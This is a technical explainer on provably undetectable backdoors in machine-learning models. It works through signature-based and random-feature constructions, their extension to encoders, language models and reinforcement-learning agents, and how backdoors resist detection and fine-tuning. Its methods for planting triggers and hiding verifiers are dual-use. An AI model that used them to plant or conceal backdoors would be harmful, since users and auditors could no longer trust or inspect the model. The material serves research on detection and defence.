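# Undetectable backdoors in classifiers, self-supervised encoders, generative models and reinforcement-learning agents

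## What an undetectable backdoor is, and how the four settings differ

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden mechanism that lets the holder of a secret, called the backdoor key, change the model's behaviour on inputs of their choice. The change to an input that activates the mechanism is called the trigger. On other inputs, the model behaves as its owner expects. Researchers had for years used "undetectable" loosely, for backdoors that the detection tools of the day missed. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) defined the term mathematically and proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for certain classifiers no efficient test can tell a tampered model from an honestly trained one.

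Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that outsources the training of a loan classifier to a company called Snoogle. The classifier takes an applicant's name, age, income, address and requested amount, and approves or refuses the loan. The bank tests the model on applications it held back from training, finds the accuracy it paid for, and starts using it. But Snoogle has built in a backdoor, and it starts selling a "profile-cleaning" service. For a fee, it tells a customer how to alter a few bits of the application, such as the least significant bits of the requested amount, so that the bank's classifier approves the loan. Spot checks will not catch this, because a sample of ordinary applications will almost never include an altered one. Goldwasser and colleagues asked whether any other check would do better.

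### The definition

The client asks the supplier to run the honest training algorithm, **Train**. It draws labelled examples from a data distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and returns a classifier $h$ that maps each input to $+1$ or $-1$. Training usually involves chance (random starting weights, a random order of examples), so two honest runs give different classifiers. An honest supplier therefore delivers one draw from a probability distribution over classifiers.

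A dishonest supplier uses a pair of algorithms instead. **Backdoor** also draws examples from $\mathcal{D}$, but returns a classifier $\tilde h$ together with a backdoor key $\mathsf{bk}$. **Activate** takes an input $x$ and the key and returns an altered input $x'$. For every $x$ in some specified set of inputs, two conditions must hold:

$$\|x - x'\| \le \gamma \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x).$$

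The left-hand condition keeps the activated input within a small distance $\gamma$ of the original, and the right-hand condition requires the label to flip. Without the distance limit, the definition would be trivial to satisfy, because replacing a rejected loan application with a richer person's could also flip the label.

Now suppose a tester receives one classifier, which came either from Train or from Backdoor, and runs some algorithm $A$ that outputs 1 for "backdoored" and 0 for "honest". The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient $A$,

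$$\bigl|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\bigr| \le n^{-\omega(1)}.$$

The left side is the tester's advantage, which is zero for blind guessing. The parameter $n$ acts like a key length, and "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$. The right side is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than $1/n$, $1/n^2$ or any other inverse power of $n$. Cryptographers call the whole condition computational indistinguishability. A tester with unlimited time might still succeed, for instance by trying every possible key.

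Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so Backdoor must produce accurate classifiers whenever Train does. For the same reason, activated inputs must be vanishingly rare in the ordinary data.

Undetectability is defined relative to the honest training procedure, Train, so a claim that a backdoor is undetectable is incomplete unless it names that procedure. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) consider a supplier who trains a network and then obfuscates it, which means rewriting it so that it computes the same function in a form nobody can follow. They prove that a backdoor can be hidden in such a network. But a client who had asked for plain gradient descent would immediately notice that the network was obfuscated. Goldwasser and colleagues make the same objection to earlier work by Moitra, Mossel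 and Sandon, whose malicious models are obfuscated programs. They argue that no natural training algorithm outputs such programs, so the models are not undetectable in the sense defined here.

### Five properties that are easy to confuse

Black-box undetectability assumes that the tester can only send inputs and read outputs. Kalavasis and colleagues show how weak this requirement is with a toy backdoor. The model checks whether the low-order bits of the input contain a password. If they do, it outputs the label encoded in the neighbouring bits; otherwise it behaves normally. A tester has almost no chance of finding a long random password through queries, but anyone who reads the code can see both the check and the password.

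A backdoor is white-box undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even when the tester has the architecture and all the weights. In the known examples for random-feature classifiers, the trainer tampers only with the random numbers that fix the first layer, and the resulting weights pass every efficient test for honest randomness. White-box undetectability implies black-box undetectability, since a tester who has the weights can run any query.

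Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, drop the limit on the tester's computing power. They require that the total variation distance between honest and backdoored models, which is the largest advantage any tester could have, tends to zero as the models grow. Their networks begin with a random matrix that compresses $n$ input coordinates to $m$, and the distance is about $\sqrt{m/n}$, up to logarithmic factors. This goes to zero far too slowly to be negligible, and Bogdanov and colleagues give a quick test, adding up the squares of the first layer's entries, whose advantage is of that order. If $n$ is ten thousand times $m$, that means roughly one part in a hundred, constants aside. Their statistical guarantee therefore does not imply the computational one defined by Goldwasser and colleagues, which leaves efficient testers practically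 no advantage. Nor does the computational guarantee imply the statistical one, because it does not limit the advantage of testers with more computing power.

Non-replicability means that seeing activated inputs does not help an onlooker exploit the backdoor on new ones. The password backdoor lacks this property because a bank clerk who reads one activated application can copy the password into the next. The random-feature backdoor lacks it too, because Activate adds the same vector to every input, and subtracting the original from the altered version reveals the key. A backdoor based on digital signatures is non-replicable because each activated application carries a code that is valid only for that application. The formal definition compares two attackers who each try to produce a new pair of nearby inputs that get different labels. One may first request activated versions of as many inputs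 as they like, while the other never sees an activated input. The first attacker's chance of success may exceed the second's by only a negligible amount. Goldwasser and colleagues chose a comparison because ordinary classifiers already have such pairs, so a rule that nobody may find any would often be impossible to satisfy.

Finally, a backdoor is unelicitable if no efficient procedure without the key can find an activating input, even with access to the weights. Such a backdoor can still be visible. An engineer who inspected a loan classifier with a signature-based backdoor might well notice a signature checker that the classifier has no reason to contain. But the checker contains only the public half of the key, and finding an input it accepts amounts to forging a signature, so the engineer could not activate the backdoor. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*,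 distinguishes four tasks: detecting a backdoor, eliciting one trigger, reconstructing the rule that decides what counts as a trigger, and removing the behaviour.

### Backdoors and ordinary adversarial examples

Classifiers that nobody has tampered with also make mistakes after tiny, well-chosen changes to an input. The changed inputs are called adversarial examples, and from the outside an input that activates a backdoor looks just like one. Anyone with some skill can search for natural adversarial examples, whereas a backdoor is planted for only the key holder to use. Even if Train were guaranteed to produce classifiers without adversarial examples, an undetectable backdoor for it would yield a classifier in which every input has one, and no efficient test could distinguish that classifier from the robust ones. Goldwasser and colleagues regard this as a serious obstacle to certifying robustness.

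Goldwasser and colleagues also compare the size of the changes needed. For inputs with $d$ coordinates, natural adversarial examples need a change of size about $\sqrt{d}$, while their backdoors need only about $d^{\varepsilon}$ for a small $\varepsilon$. Bogdanov and colleagues find this insufficient because Goldwasser and colleagues never analysed what someone without the key can achieve. In one of the white-box constructions, according to Bogdanov and colleagues, such a person can efficiently outdo the key holder. If that is right, undetectability alone does not show that the key gives its holder an advantage. Showing that takes a separate proof that people without the key cannot do as well, which Bogdanov and colleagues require in their own definition.

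### The four settings

The loan classifier is an example of supervised classification. The model is trained on inputs paired with their correct answers, and it outputs one label from a short, fixed list.

In self-supervised pretraining, the developer trains a network without human-provided labels, on a task whose correct answers come from the raw data, such as recognising that two crops come from the same photograph. The result is an encoder, a network that turns an input into a vector of numbers called an embedding. Other people then build classifiers or search tools on top of the encoder, and its developer may not know what decisions it will be used for.

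Generative models train on large collections of text or images and produce new text or images similar to them. A language model learns to predict the next word or word fragment, and writes by sampling them one at a time. An image generator typically starts from random noise and a written description. The range of possible outputs is very large, and the same input can give a different output each time.

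Reinforcement learning, in its basic form, has no fixed dataset. An agent acts in an environment, such as a game or a simulated robot, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its policy (the function from observations to actions) to collect more reward. The data it learns from therefore depends on its earlier actions. The settings also overlap. Developers often finish training a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is the policy, trained to increase the predicted reward.

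### What an extension has to settle

The bank example leaves implicit several choices that an author must state in the other settings, beginning with the honest reference distribution. Proofs are easiest when the honest weights follow a known formula. If Train draws its first layer from a Gaussian distribution, for example, a proof can compare the tampered weights with that distribution. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that pretrained models have fixed weights, and nobody can write down the distribution they came from. Kalavasis and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing any training method, provided that obfuscation follows it. Bogdanov and colleagues object that even the honest models must then contain obfuscated circuits, which they find contrived. Their own theorem is also restrictive, since it requires a frozen random first layer, integer inputs, and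 later layers that neither stretch nor shrink distances by much. For a reinforcement-learning agent, the reference distribution would have to account for randomness in the environment and in the agent's exploration, because both affect the policy that honest training produces.

The settings also differ in what counts as activating the backdoor. For a classifier, it is a flipped label. An embedding has no label to flip, so Bogdanov and colleagues use near-collisions: two different inputs $x$ and $x'$ with $\|M(x')-M(x)\|\le\delta$, where $M$ is the model and $\delta$ is tiny. Their key is a vector that can be added to any input $x$ to produce such an $x'$. Unlike in the loan case, where a small change to the input had a large effect on the output, a comparatively large change here has almost none, so a system that relies on the embedding would treat the two inputs as practically the same.

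An attacker can choose from a wider range of behaviours with language models. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) gives a simple case in which the word "Instance" in a text makes the model classify its sentiment as negative, whatever the text says. That backdoor only changes a label, whereas Kalavasis and colleagues allow the activated model to answer as a completely different model of the attacker's choosing. Experimenters often prefer a fixed reply because it is easy to score. Kaneko, for example, counts the backdoor as firing only if the output exactly matches one constant string. For an agent, a single wrong action may do no harm, so a useful criterion would probably have to cover a whole episode, for example by measuring the total reward or checking whether the agent reaches a state the attacker wanted.

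The attacker's control over the input matters more than the formal definition suggests. A loan applicant can freely set the low-order digits of the numbers on the form. Text has no low-order digits, and any reader can see a changed letter. Kalavasis and colleagues therefore use steganography, which hides one message inside another, so that a single prompt carries both a legitimate request and the trigger. An agent's observations come from sensors or a simulator and depend on its own movements. An attacker could put an object where the agent will see it, but would rarely control every pixel of the view, so a trigger that works only when every bit is right might be impossible to deliver.

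The last choice is whether the activated behaviour may be noticeable. The definition of undetectability compares only the models, and the tester never receives an activated input, so a backdoor can meet the strictest white-box standard even if its use is noticeable. An improperly approved loan looks like any other approved loan, but a language model that suddenly answers in a different manner, or a robot that drives off its route, leaves a record. Whoever keeps the logs may then have the input that caused the behaviour, and if the backdoor is also replicable, that input can be enough to copy it. Some defences look for the activating inputs. In *DEFUSE* (2026), for example, the defender has a suspicious encoder and tries to identify these inputs as they arrive.

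### How the secret reaches the model

The installation channel is the route by which the secret enters the model. Three channels cover most known cases, and they differ considerably in what an attacker can hide through them.

An attacker who can change only the training labels is the most restricted. FLIP, an attack that *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) takes as its starting point, works this way and leaves every training image as collected. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, flipping 3% of the labels made the backdoor fire on 99.7% of test images that carried the trigger and lowered accuracy on clean images by about three points. This success rate does not show that the backdoor is cryptographically concealed. Kaneko proves that a training run that installs a trigger rule from labelled examples is also an efficient way to learn that rule from such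 examples. A defender who holds as many examples as the attacker used can therefore rerun the procedure and recover the rule. The theorem assumes that the training inputs come from the same distribution on which the attacker later uses the backdoor, and FLIP does not obviously meet this condition because its training images are untouched.

This channel also changes with the setting. Self-supervised pretraining uses no labels, so the attacker has to add poisoned items to the raw data or control the pretraining itself, which are the two scenarios in *DEFUSE*. Human feedback provides labels in another form, and Kaneko's theorem extends to poisoned preference pairs by treating everything from the preferences to the final policy as one training procedure.

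Tampering with the training randomness is far less conspicuous. In the random-feature constructions, the trainer uses the client's data and runs the client's algorithm faithfully. Even a cryptographic proof that every step was computed correctly would not rule out a backdoor, unless the client also had some assurance about where the random numbers came from.

Changing the weights directly gives the attacker the most freedom. In both the signature-based and the obfuscated backdoor, the attacker builds the mechanism into a finished model this way. The risk is that the mechanism leaves a structure that Train would never have produced, so a signature checker can remain undetected however many times the model is queried and still be obvious to someone who inspects the network. Kaneko also lists rarer routes, including training inputs optimised against the key and an outside service that the model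 consults when it runs.

### What proofs and experiments can establish

A proof of undetectability covers every efficient test, including tests that nobody has thought of yet. The guarantee holds only if some mathematical problem, such as finding short vectors in high-dimensional lattices, is hard, and if the model comes from the training algorithm Train named in the theorem. It is also asymptotic, meaning that it describes what happens as $n$ grows. Applying it to a network of a given size requires an estimate of how hard the problem is at that size.

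An experiment tests particular detectors on particular models. If they all miss the backdoor, the experiment has shown detector evasion, and a later detector may well catch it. This is why Goldwasser and colleagues complain of "cat-and-mouse games" between research groups. They discuss work by Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, who wrote backdoors into network weights by hand and reported that these introduce no artefacts. That claim rested on beating existing defences, without a definition of an artefact or a hardness assumption. Goldwasser and colleagues still think it plausible that some of these backdoors would meet the formal definition of undetectability, though nobody had proved it either way.

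Experiments can, however, refute undetectability, because one efficient detector that works reliably is enough to refute it for the backdoor it catches. Goldwasser and colleagues use similar reasoning to suggest that data poisoning is unlikely to give white-box undetectability, since spectral defences have succeeded in finding the statistical traces that poisoned examples leave in a network's internal representations. Experiments are also the only way to learn several things that the proofs don't establish, such as whether a backdoor can be installed in a network of realistic size, how much it reduces accuracy, and how often it activates when the trigger is slightly damaged.

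## Proof that query testing cannot find a signature-based backdoor

The bank in the loan example can test its classifier by running it on as many applications as it likes and checking the answers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that no efficient testing of this kind can reveal a backdoor built from digital signatures. The proof assumes very little about the classifier, so it applies well beyond classification. A simpler backdoor without cryptography shows how the parts work together.

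### The checksum version

Take a neural network $N$ whose input is a list of $d$ numbers. The supplier divides the $d$ positions into $n$ groups $I_1,\dots,I_n$ and picks a random secret bit $v_i$ for each group. An extra circuit counts the non-negative numbers in each group and records whether the count is odd (1) or even (0). The checksum $c$ passes when all $n$ results match the secret bits:

$$c(x)=1 \iff \bigoplus_{j\in I_i}\mathrm{sgn}(x_j)=v_i\ \text{ for every } i.$$

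Here $\mathrm{sgn}$ is 1 for a non-negative number and 0 for a negative one, and $\oplus$ adds bits modulo 2.

The altered network computes $N(x)$ and $c(x)$ side by side. A switch at the end outputs $N(x)$ if the checksum fails and the sign of one designated input coordinate if it passes. To activate an input, the key holder sets the sign of that coordinate to the label they want, then flips the sign of one number in every group whose parity is wrong. This takes at most $n+1$ sign changes.

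An input chosen without knowledge of the secret bits passes the backdoor's check with probability $2^{-n}$, so a tester who sends $q$ inputs triggers the backdoor with probability at most $q/2^n$. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest setting $n$ to about 2048. The bound holds however much computing the tester does between queries, so hiding a backdoor from queries alone requires no cryptographic assumption.

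Anyone who can read the network, rather than only see its answers, can find the groups and the secret bits. Anyone who knows the groups can also work out the secret bits from a single activated input by computing its parities, and can then activate any other input. Digital signatures fix the second weakness but not the first.

### What a digital signature is

A digital signature is a string of bits that shows who approved a message. A signature scheme has three algorithms. The first generates a secret signing key $\mathsf{sk}$ and a matching verification key $\mathsf{vk}$, which its owner can publish. The second uses $\mathsf{sk}$ to compute a signature $\sigma$ for a message $m$. The third, Verify, takes $\mathsf{vk}$, $m$ and $\sigma$, and accepts or rejects the signature.

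RSA, one of the oldest signature schemes, can be illustrated with small numbers. Suppose the public key is 33 and 3, and the secret key is 7. To sign the message 4, the owner computes $4^7=16384$ and keeps the remainder after division by 33, which is 16. To check the signature, anyone can compute $16^3=4096$, whose remainder is 4, the original message. Working out the secret key from the public key requires the factors of 33. Factoring 33 is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to factor the product of two sufficiently large primes. Real systems sign a hash of the message, which is a short digest of fixed length. Without the hash, a forger could pick any signature and compute a message that it fits.

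An attacker who holds $\mathsf{vk}$ and can request signatures on any messages they like must have only a negligible chance of producing a message-signature pair that Verify accepts and that they did not receive from the owner. This security requirement also applies to new signatures on messages that the owner has already signed.

Cryptographers can build schemes with this property if one-way functions exist. A computer can evaluate such a function quickly, but no efficient algorithm can reverse it on typical outputs. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and a proof would also settle whether P equals NP. But most of modern cryptography depends on them, so the theorem's assumption is about as mild as any in cryptography.

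### The construction and the proof

The supplier first trains an honest classifier $h$, then generates a pair of keys. Goldwasser and colleagues treat an input as a string of bits in three parts, $x=(w,y,\sigma)$. In the loan example, $w$ would be nearly the whole application, while $y$ (one bit) and $\sigma$ ($n$ bits) would occupy low-order digits that nobody looks at. The backdoored classifier is

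$$\tilde h(w,y,\sigma)=\begin{cases}(-1)^y & \text{if Verify}(\mathsf{vk},(w,y),\sigma)\text{ accepts,}\\ h(w,y,\sigma) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The backdoor key is $\mathsf{sk}$. To activate an application, the key's holder chooses $y$ for the label they want, signs $(w,y)$, and writes the signature into the last part of the application. This changes at most $n+1$ bits. The supplier needs no training data to add the backdoor and could add it to a classifier that somebody else had trained.

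The security proof is a reduction that turns any efficient, successful tester into an efficient forger. Since no efficient forger exists, no such tester exists either. Suppose a tester $T$ can distinguish $\tilde h$ from $h$ by sending queries. The two models give the same answer on every input without a valid signature, so the test runs identically on both until $T$ sends an input that contains a message with a valid signature.

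A forger who has only $\mathsf{vk}$ can exploit this. The forger trains an honest classifier, attaches the verifier, and lets $T$ query the result. Neither step requires the signing key. The forger runs Verify on each query and submits the first one that passes. This succeeds whenever $T$ reaches a difference between the models, so

$$\bigl|\Pr[T^{h}=1]-\Pr[T^{\tilde h}=1]\bigr|\;\le\;\Pr[T\text{ sends a valid signature}]\;\le\; n^{-\omega(1)},$$

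where $T^h$ means the tester with query access to $h$. The last inequality is the unforgeability of the signature scheme.

The same argument covers testers who can read the model. The forger has the complete description of $\tilde h$ and could give it to the tester without weakening the proof. The backdoor is therefore unelicitable even for a tester who has all the weights and has noticed the verifier.

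### How likely a lucky hit is

Suppose each message has exactly one valid $n$-bit signature. A tester who fixes the message and tries $q$ different $n$-bit strings finds the signature with probability $q/2^n$. A 20-bit signature has 1,048,576 possible values, so a million queries would find the backdoor about 95% of the time.

Van Harskamp's master's thesis, *Implementing undetectable backdoor attacks in AI models* (2025), used 1024-bit RSA signatures. A tester who made a billion queries a second for a hundred years would send about $3\times10^{18}$ queries, fewer than $2^{62}$. The chance of a hit would then be below $2^{62}/2^{1024}=2^{-962}$, or less than one in $10^{289}$.

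This counts only blind guessing. Someone with the public key could instead try to factor it, which is very hard but vastly easier than making $2^{1024}$ guesses. A tester limited to queries does not have the public key.

### Why activated inputs do not help an onlooker

A bank clerk who has collected activated applications cannot reuse their signatures on a new one, and unforgeability rules out producing a fresh signature.

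The signature must also cover $y$, the bit that sets the output. Otherwise, the clerk could take an application activated for refusal, flip that bit, and have it approved. Van Harskamp's implementation prevents this by using the last character of the signed message to determine the output.

The formal definition compares an attacker who may request activated inputs with one who never sees any. It also counts pairs of nearby inputs unrelated to the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore build the second attacker out of the first. The second attacker generates a fresh pair of keys, replaces the model's verification key with the new one, and runs the first attacker on the modified model, using the new signing key to answer every request. If the pair of inputs that the first attacker returns contains no valid signature, its labels come from the underlying classifier $h$, so the pair also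 works on the original model. If the pair did contain a new valid signature, the first attacker would have forged it.

The proof requires a small change to their definition, which bars the attacker from returning a received activated input as the second member of the pair but not as the first. Read literally, the definition lets an attacker win by requesting one activated input and returning it with the original in reverse order. Excluding received inputs from both positions fixes this.

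In practice, the guarantee can be no stronger than the hash function. Two messages with the same digest share a signature, so a clerk who found such a pair could move a signature from one to the other. Van Harskamp notes that with SHA-256, a standard hash with 256-bit digests, a 50% chance of finding a collision takes about $2^{128}$ attempts. At a billion attempts per second, this would take roughly $10^{22}$ years.

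### Persistence under further training

A client who suspects nothing may still adjust the model, typically by running gradient descent on new data. This changes each weight in proportion to the derivative of a loss, which measures how badly the model performs. One might hope that the adjustment would gradually remove the backdoor.

Further training on new data usually will not remove the backdoor, according to Goldwasser and colleagues. The new data contain no valid signatures, so the verifier outputs "reject" on all of them. If its last unit is a threshold or a ReLU (a unit that outputs zero for every negative input), a small change to a weight inside the verifier does not change that output. The derivatives with respect to the verifier's weights are therefore zero, and gradient descent leaves those weights unchanged while the rest of the network learns normally.

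They then prove something much more general. For every network $N$ of depth $d$, there is a network $N'$ of depth $d+1$ and about three times the size that computes the same function and has zero gradient for every loss. $N'$ consists of three copies of $N$ that share one input, plus a final unit that takes a majority vote by checking whether

$$v_1+v_2+v_3\ge \tfrac32,$$

where $v_1,v_2,v_3\in\{0,1\}$ are the outputs of the copies. Changing one weight inside a copy can alter at most that copy's vote, and the other two outvote it. The final unit has slack as well. The three votes always agree, so its threshold can sit anywhere between 0 and 3. No small change to a single weight affects the output on any input, which makes every derivative zero. By the chain rule, the gradient of any loss computed from the outputs is zero too, and each step of gradient descent returns the weights it started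 with.

The theorem is correct but artificial. The proof assumes networks of threshold units that output 0 or 1. Such networks already have zero derivatives except where a unit sits exactly on its threshold, so engineers do not train them by ordinary gradient descent. The proof also does not cover weight decay, a common addition to the loss that penalises large weights directly, because the derivative of the penalty does not pass through the outputs. Fine-tuning the model on a new task would also be a very effective test for tampering, because the client would see no change at all, whatever the data and the loss. The narrower observation about the frozen verifier is more worrying, because there the model responds to training as the client expects.

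### The argument does not need classification

Goldwasser and colleagues state the theorem for supervised models with outputs between $-1$ and $1$. But the reduction requires only that the two models agree on every input without a valid signature. It never uses a label, a data distribution or any fact about how training works. The result below is derived from their proof, but they do not claim it.

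Let $f$ be any function that a computer can evaluate efficiently, with outputs of any kind, and let $g$ be any other such function, chosen by the attacker. Define

$$\tilde f(x)=\begin{cases}g(x)&\text{if }x\text{ contains a valid signature on the rest of }x,\\ f(x)&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The forger from the earlier proof works unchanged, so no efficient tester can use queries to distinguish $\tilde f$ from $f$. If $f$ is an encoder, $g$ could return the embedding of an image the attacker picked. If $f$ is a policy, $g$ could be a second policy.

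The proof needs one more step for text generators, because the same prompt can give different outputs. Let $f(x;r)$ be the model, where $r$ is the random numbers used in sampling, and suppose that $\tilde f$ samples exactly as $f$ does whenever the signature check fails. If the tester is run on both models with the same random numbers, the two runs can differ only after it sends a valid signature. The tester's advantage is therefore again at most the probability of a forgery. The same bound holds if the model reveals its output probabilities instead of a sample.

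A language model also reads its own output as it writes, and an agent's actions affect what it observes next, so $x$ should stand for everything the model has received so far. A valid signature might then appear without the tester having typed it. But if the model and its environment produced one with more than negligible probability, anyone could forge signatures by running them. The argument therefore still holds if the environment can be simulated efficiently and contains nothing that depends on $\mathsf{sk}$.

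*LoRo-Mark* (2026), a proposal for watermarking AI agents, argues instead that constructions for classifiers cannot transfer directly, because agents reason in several steps, call tools and form plans. These features do make it harder to design activated behaviour that is useful, or recognisable as a watermark across a whole task. They do not affect the reduction, which places no conditions on $g$. The reduction does not establish whether an attacker can deliver a signature to the model, or whether the verifier escapes notice.

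### Finding room for the signature

In *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra (2025) built the backdoor for image classifiers. They hid a message and its signature in the least significant bits of the pixel values, where the eye cannot see them. A decoder extracts both and passes them to a verifier, which runs as a separate block beside the network. If the signature is valid, the verifier changes the network's output so that a wrong label ranks first.

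The activated images reduced the accuracy of ResNet-18, a standard network, from 92.29% to 0.80% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.11% to 1.03% on ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. These results confirm that the switch works, as the construction already guarantees.

The trigger was brittle. One wrong pixel kept the backdoor from firing, and accuracy stayed at the clean level. Ngo and colleagues assume that the attacker can supply unprocessed images, but a service that resizes or compresses uploads would probably destroy the signature. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits so that a decoder can repair some damage, but the extra bits take up still more of the input.

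Small images have little room for a signature. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. At one hidden bit per value, it can hold a 512-bit signature from the widely used Ed25519 scheme, but not a signature of roughly 19,000 bits from Dilithium2, which is designed to resist quantum computers. Ngo and colleagues could therefore test Dilithium2 only on ImageNet images, which they scaled to 224 by 224 pixels.

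Their design also departs from the theorem because the signature covers only a hidden message, not the picture. The message consists of a text chosen by the attacker and the image's true label, and the image carries it along with the signature. Someone who obtained one activated image could copy its hidden bits into another, and the verifier would accept them. The attack as described therefore lacks the non-replicability that Ngo and colleagues claim. The 2022 construction prevents this kind of copying because its signature covers all the rest of the input.

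A signature is even harder to hide in text. Van Harskamp put a signature backdoor into a version of TinyBERT, a small language model, that scores how close two sentences are in meaning. The signature appears as 256 characters of apparent gibberish at the end of the input. A program that passes text along might not flag it, but any human reader would notice it. To trigger an agent through its environment, an attacker would have to get every bit of a signature through a camera or some other sensor.

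### Hiding the verifier

The proof assumes that the tester sees only the model's answers, but a real service also reveals how long it takes to respond. The backdoored model has to check every input for a signature, because any input might carry one. Ngo and colleagues report that extracting a Dilithium2 signature and its message made processing an activated ImageNet picture take up to 25.8 times as long as on the clean ResNet-18. The relative slowdown was smaller for larger networks, and they expect parallel decoding to reduce it. Still, a client who knew how fast the clean model should run could detect a delay that large by timing the responses.

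Van Harskamp's RSA check added no measurable delay. His test batch took an average of 0.46 seconds with the backdoor and 0.49 without it over ten runs. But the check is ordinary program code that anyone who opened the model would recognise. He therefore built a second version with the Unbalanced Oil and Vinegar signature scheme, whose verification consists mostly of matrix operations and so looks more like part of a neural network. This version took 3.24 seconds, including 2.22 for a hash function he had also written as a network.

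That disguise weakens the security argument, because van Harskamp has no proof that the hash is secure, and a clerk who could find collisions could reuse signatures. The hash is his modification of a 2007 design. He found that certain values reduced the original to a constant function, which made collisions easy to find. He excluded those values and saw no further problems in testing.

Goldwasser and colleagues had proposed a similar disguise in theory. They showed that a verifier for a lattice-based signature scheme fits into four layers of threshold and sine units, so it need not make a deep network deeper. They thought the result would look more natural than a general-purpose verifier but could not prove that it was undetectable to someone with the weights. Kaneko therefore lists the signature backdoor as undetectable only in the black-box sense. The white-box guarantee belongs to the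 separate random-feature constructions, although *LoRo-Mark* also attributes it to the signature backdoor.

Kalavasis and colleagues proved that obfuscation can hide the verification code, but this works only if the client expects an obfuscated model. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor can be both non-replicable and white-box undetectable in a model that comes straight from a natural training algorithm.

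## Proof that weights can hide a backdoor in random-feature classifiers

In the random-feature backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, the trainer tampers only with the random numbers in the first layer, so the network contains no added checker, unlike in the signature backdoor. Their proof of white-box undetectability holds even if the tester also has the training data. The proof covers one training method, Random Fourier Features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007.

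### Learning with random features

A linear classifier multiplies each coordinate of the input by a weight, adds the results and outputs the sign of the sum. On its own, it can draw only a flat boundary between two classes. Rahimi and Recht's method first computes $m$ random functions of the input, called features, and then trains a linear classifier on their values:

$$h(x)=\mathrm{sgn}\Bigl(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

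Here $\langle g_i,x\rangle$ is the inner product, which multiplies matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results. For each feature, the trainer draws the $d$ entries of $g_i$ independently from a standard Gaussian distribution and the phase $b_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1. The trainer then keeps this first layer fixed and learns only the output weights $w_i$.

The quantity in the inner brackets is an angle measured in full turns, so adding 1 to it leaves the cosine unchanged and adding ½ reverses the cosine's sign.

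Random features are useful because they take similar values on nearby inputs. The product of a feature's values at $x$ and $y$, averaged over many features, is close to $\tfrac12 e^{-2\pi^2\|x-y\|^2}$. The exponential is 0.82 for inputs 0.1 apart and 0.007 for inputs 0.5 apart, so the trained classifier in effect compares a new input with its close neighbours in the training data.

### A key that flips every cosine

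The backdoor key is a vector $s$, and activating an input means adding $s$ to it. A dishonest trainer chooses the first layer so that every $\langle g_i,s\rangle$ is close to a half-integer, such as 0.5, 2.5 or −0.5. Adding the key then shifts every phase by half a turn, plus some whole turns that have no effect, and each cosine changes sign:

$$\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i,x+s\rangle+b_i)\bigr)\approx-\cos\bigl(2\pi(\langle g_i,x\rangle+b_i)\bigr).$$

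Take a toy classifier with two input coordinates and three features. The key is $s=(1,2)$ and the input is $x=(1,1)$.

| $g_i$ | $b_i$ | $\langle g_i,s\rangle$ | Cosine at $x$ | Cosine at $x+s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1.0) | 0.6 | 2.5 | 0.81 | −0.81 |
| (−0.7, 0.6) | 0.4 | 0.5 | −0.31 | 0.31 |
| (1.1, −0.8) | 0.9 | −0.5 | 0.31 | −0.31 |

If training sets the output weights to 1, 1 and 2, the sum at $x$ is $0.81-0.31+0.62=1.12$, and the label is $+1$. At $x+s$ the sum is $-1.12$, and the label is $-1$. Any other output weights would also give sums of opposite sign at $x$ and $x+s$, so the trainer can choose the first layer without knowing them.

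In the theorem, the match is only approximate, with each $\langle g_i,s\rangle$ within $d^{-b}$ of a half-integer for a constant $b$ that the trainer can choose. If the vector of output weights has length 1, the errors in the cosines change the sum by at most about $\sqrt m\,d^{-b}$. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore assume that the sum is never too close to zero on the inputs of interest, and take $b$ large enough for the flip to succeed. The classification of an input very near the decision boundary might not flip, but they point out that standard methods for finding adversarial examples can handle such inputs.

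For any constant $c$, Goldwasser and colleagues can build a key that changes only $p=d^{1/c}$ of the input's $d$ coordinates and has length $2\sqrt p$. With $d=10{,}000$ and $c=2$, the key changes 100 coordinates and has length 20.

### Continuous Learning With Errors

The trainer still needs weight vectors that have this hidden regularity and pass for Gaussian ones. They come from a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors (CLWE), which Joan Bruna, Oded Regev and colleagues introduced in 2021. A solver receives many pairs $(y,z)$, where $y$ is a Gaussian vector with $p$ coordinates and $z$ is a number between 0 and 1. Either $z$ is random and unrelated to $y$, or there is a secret vector $u$ of length 1 such that

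$$z=\gamma\langle y,u\rangle+e \pmod 1,$$

where $e$ is a small Gaussian error. The solver has to decide which of the two is the case.

Without the "mod 1", ordinary linear regression would find $u$. The "mod 1" discards the whole-number part. The factor $\gamma$ is at least $2\sqrt p$, so for $p=100$ the discarded whole numbers typically range over dozens of values.

To get weight vectors from this problem, one keeps only the vectors $y$ whose $z$ is close to ½. For these, $\gamma\langle y,u\rangle$ is close to a half-integer, so $s=\gamma u$ works as a key. These vectors lie in thin parallel slices perpendicular to $u$ and $1/\gamma$ apart, whereas ordinary Gaussian points are spread smoothly in every direction. Researchers call this distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Goldwasser and colleagues place one such vector in $p$ randomly chosen coordinates and fill the other $d-p$ with ordinary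 Gaussian numbers.

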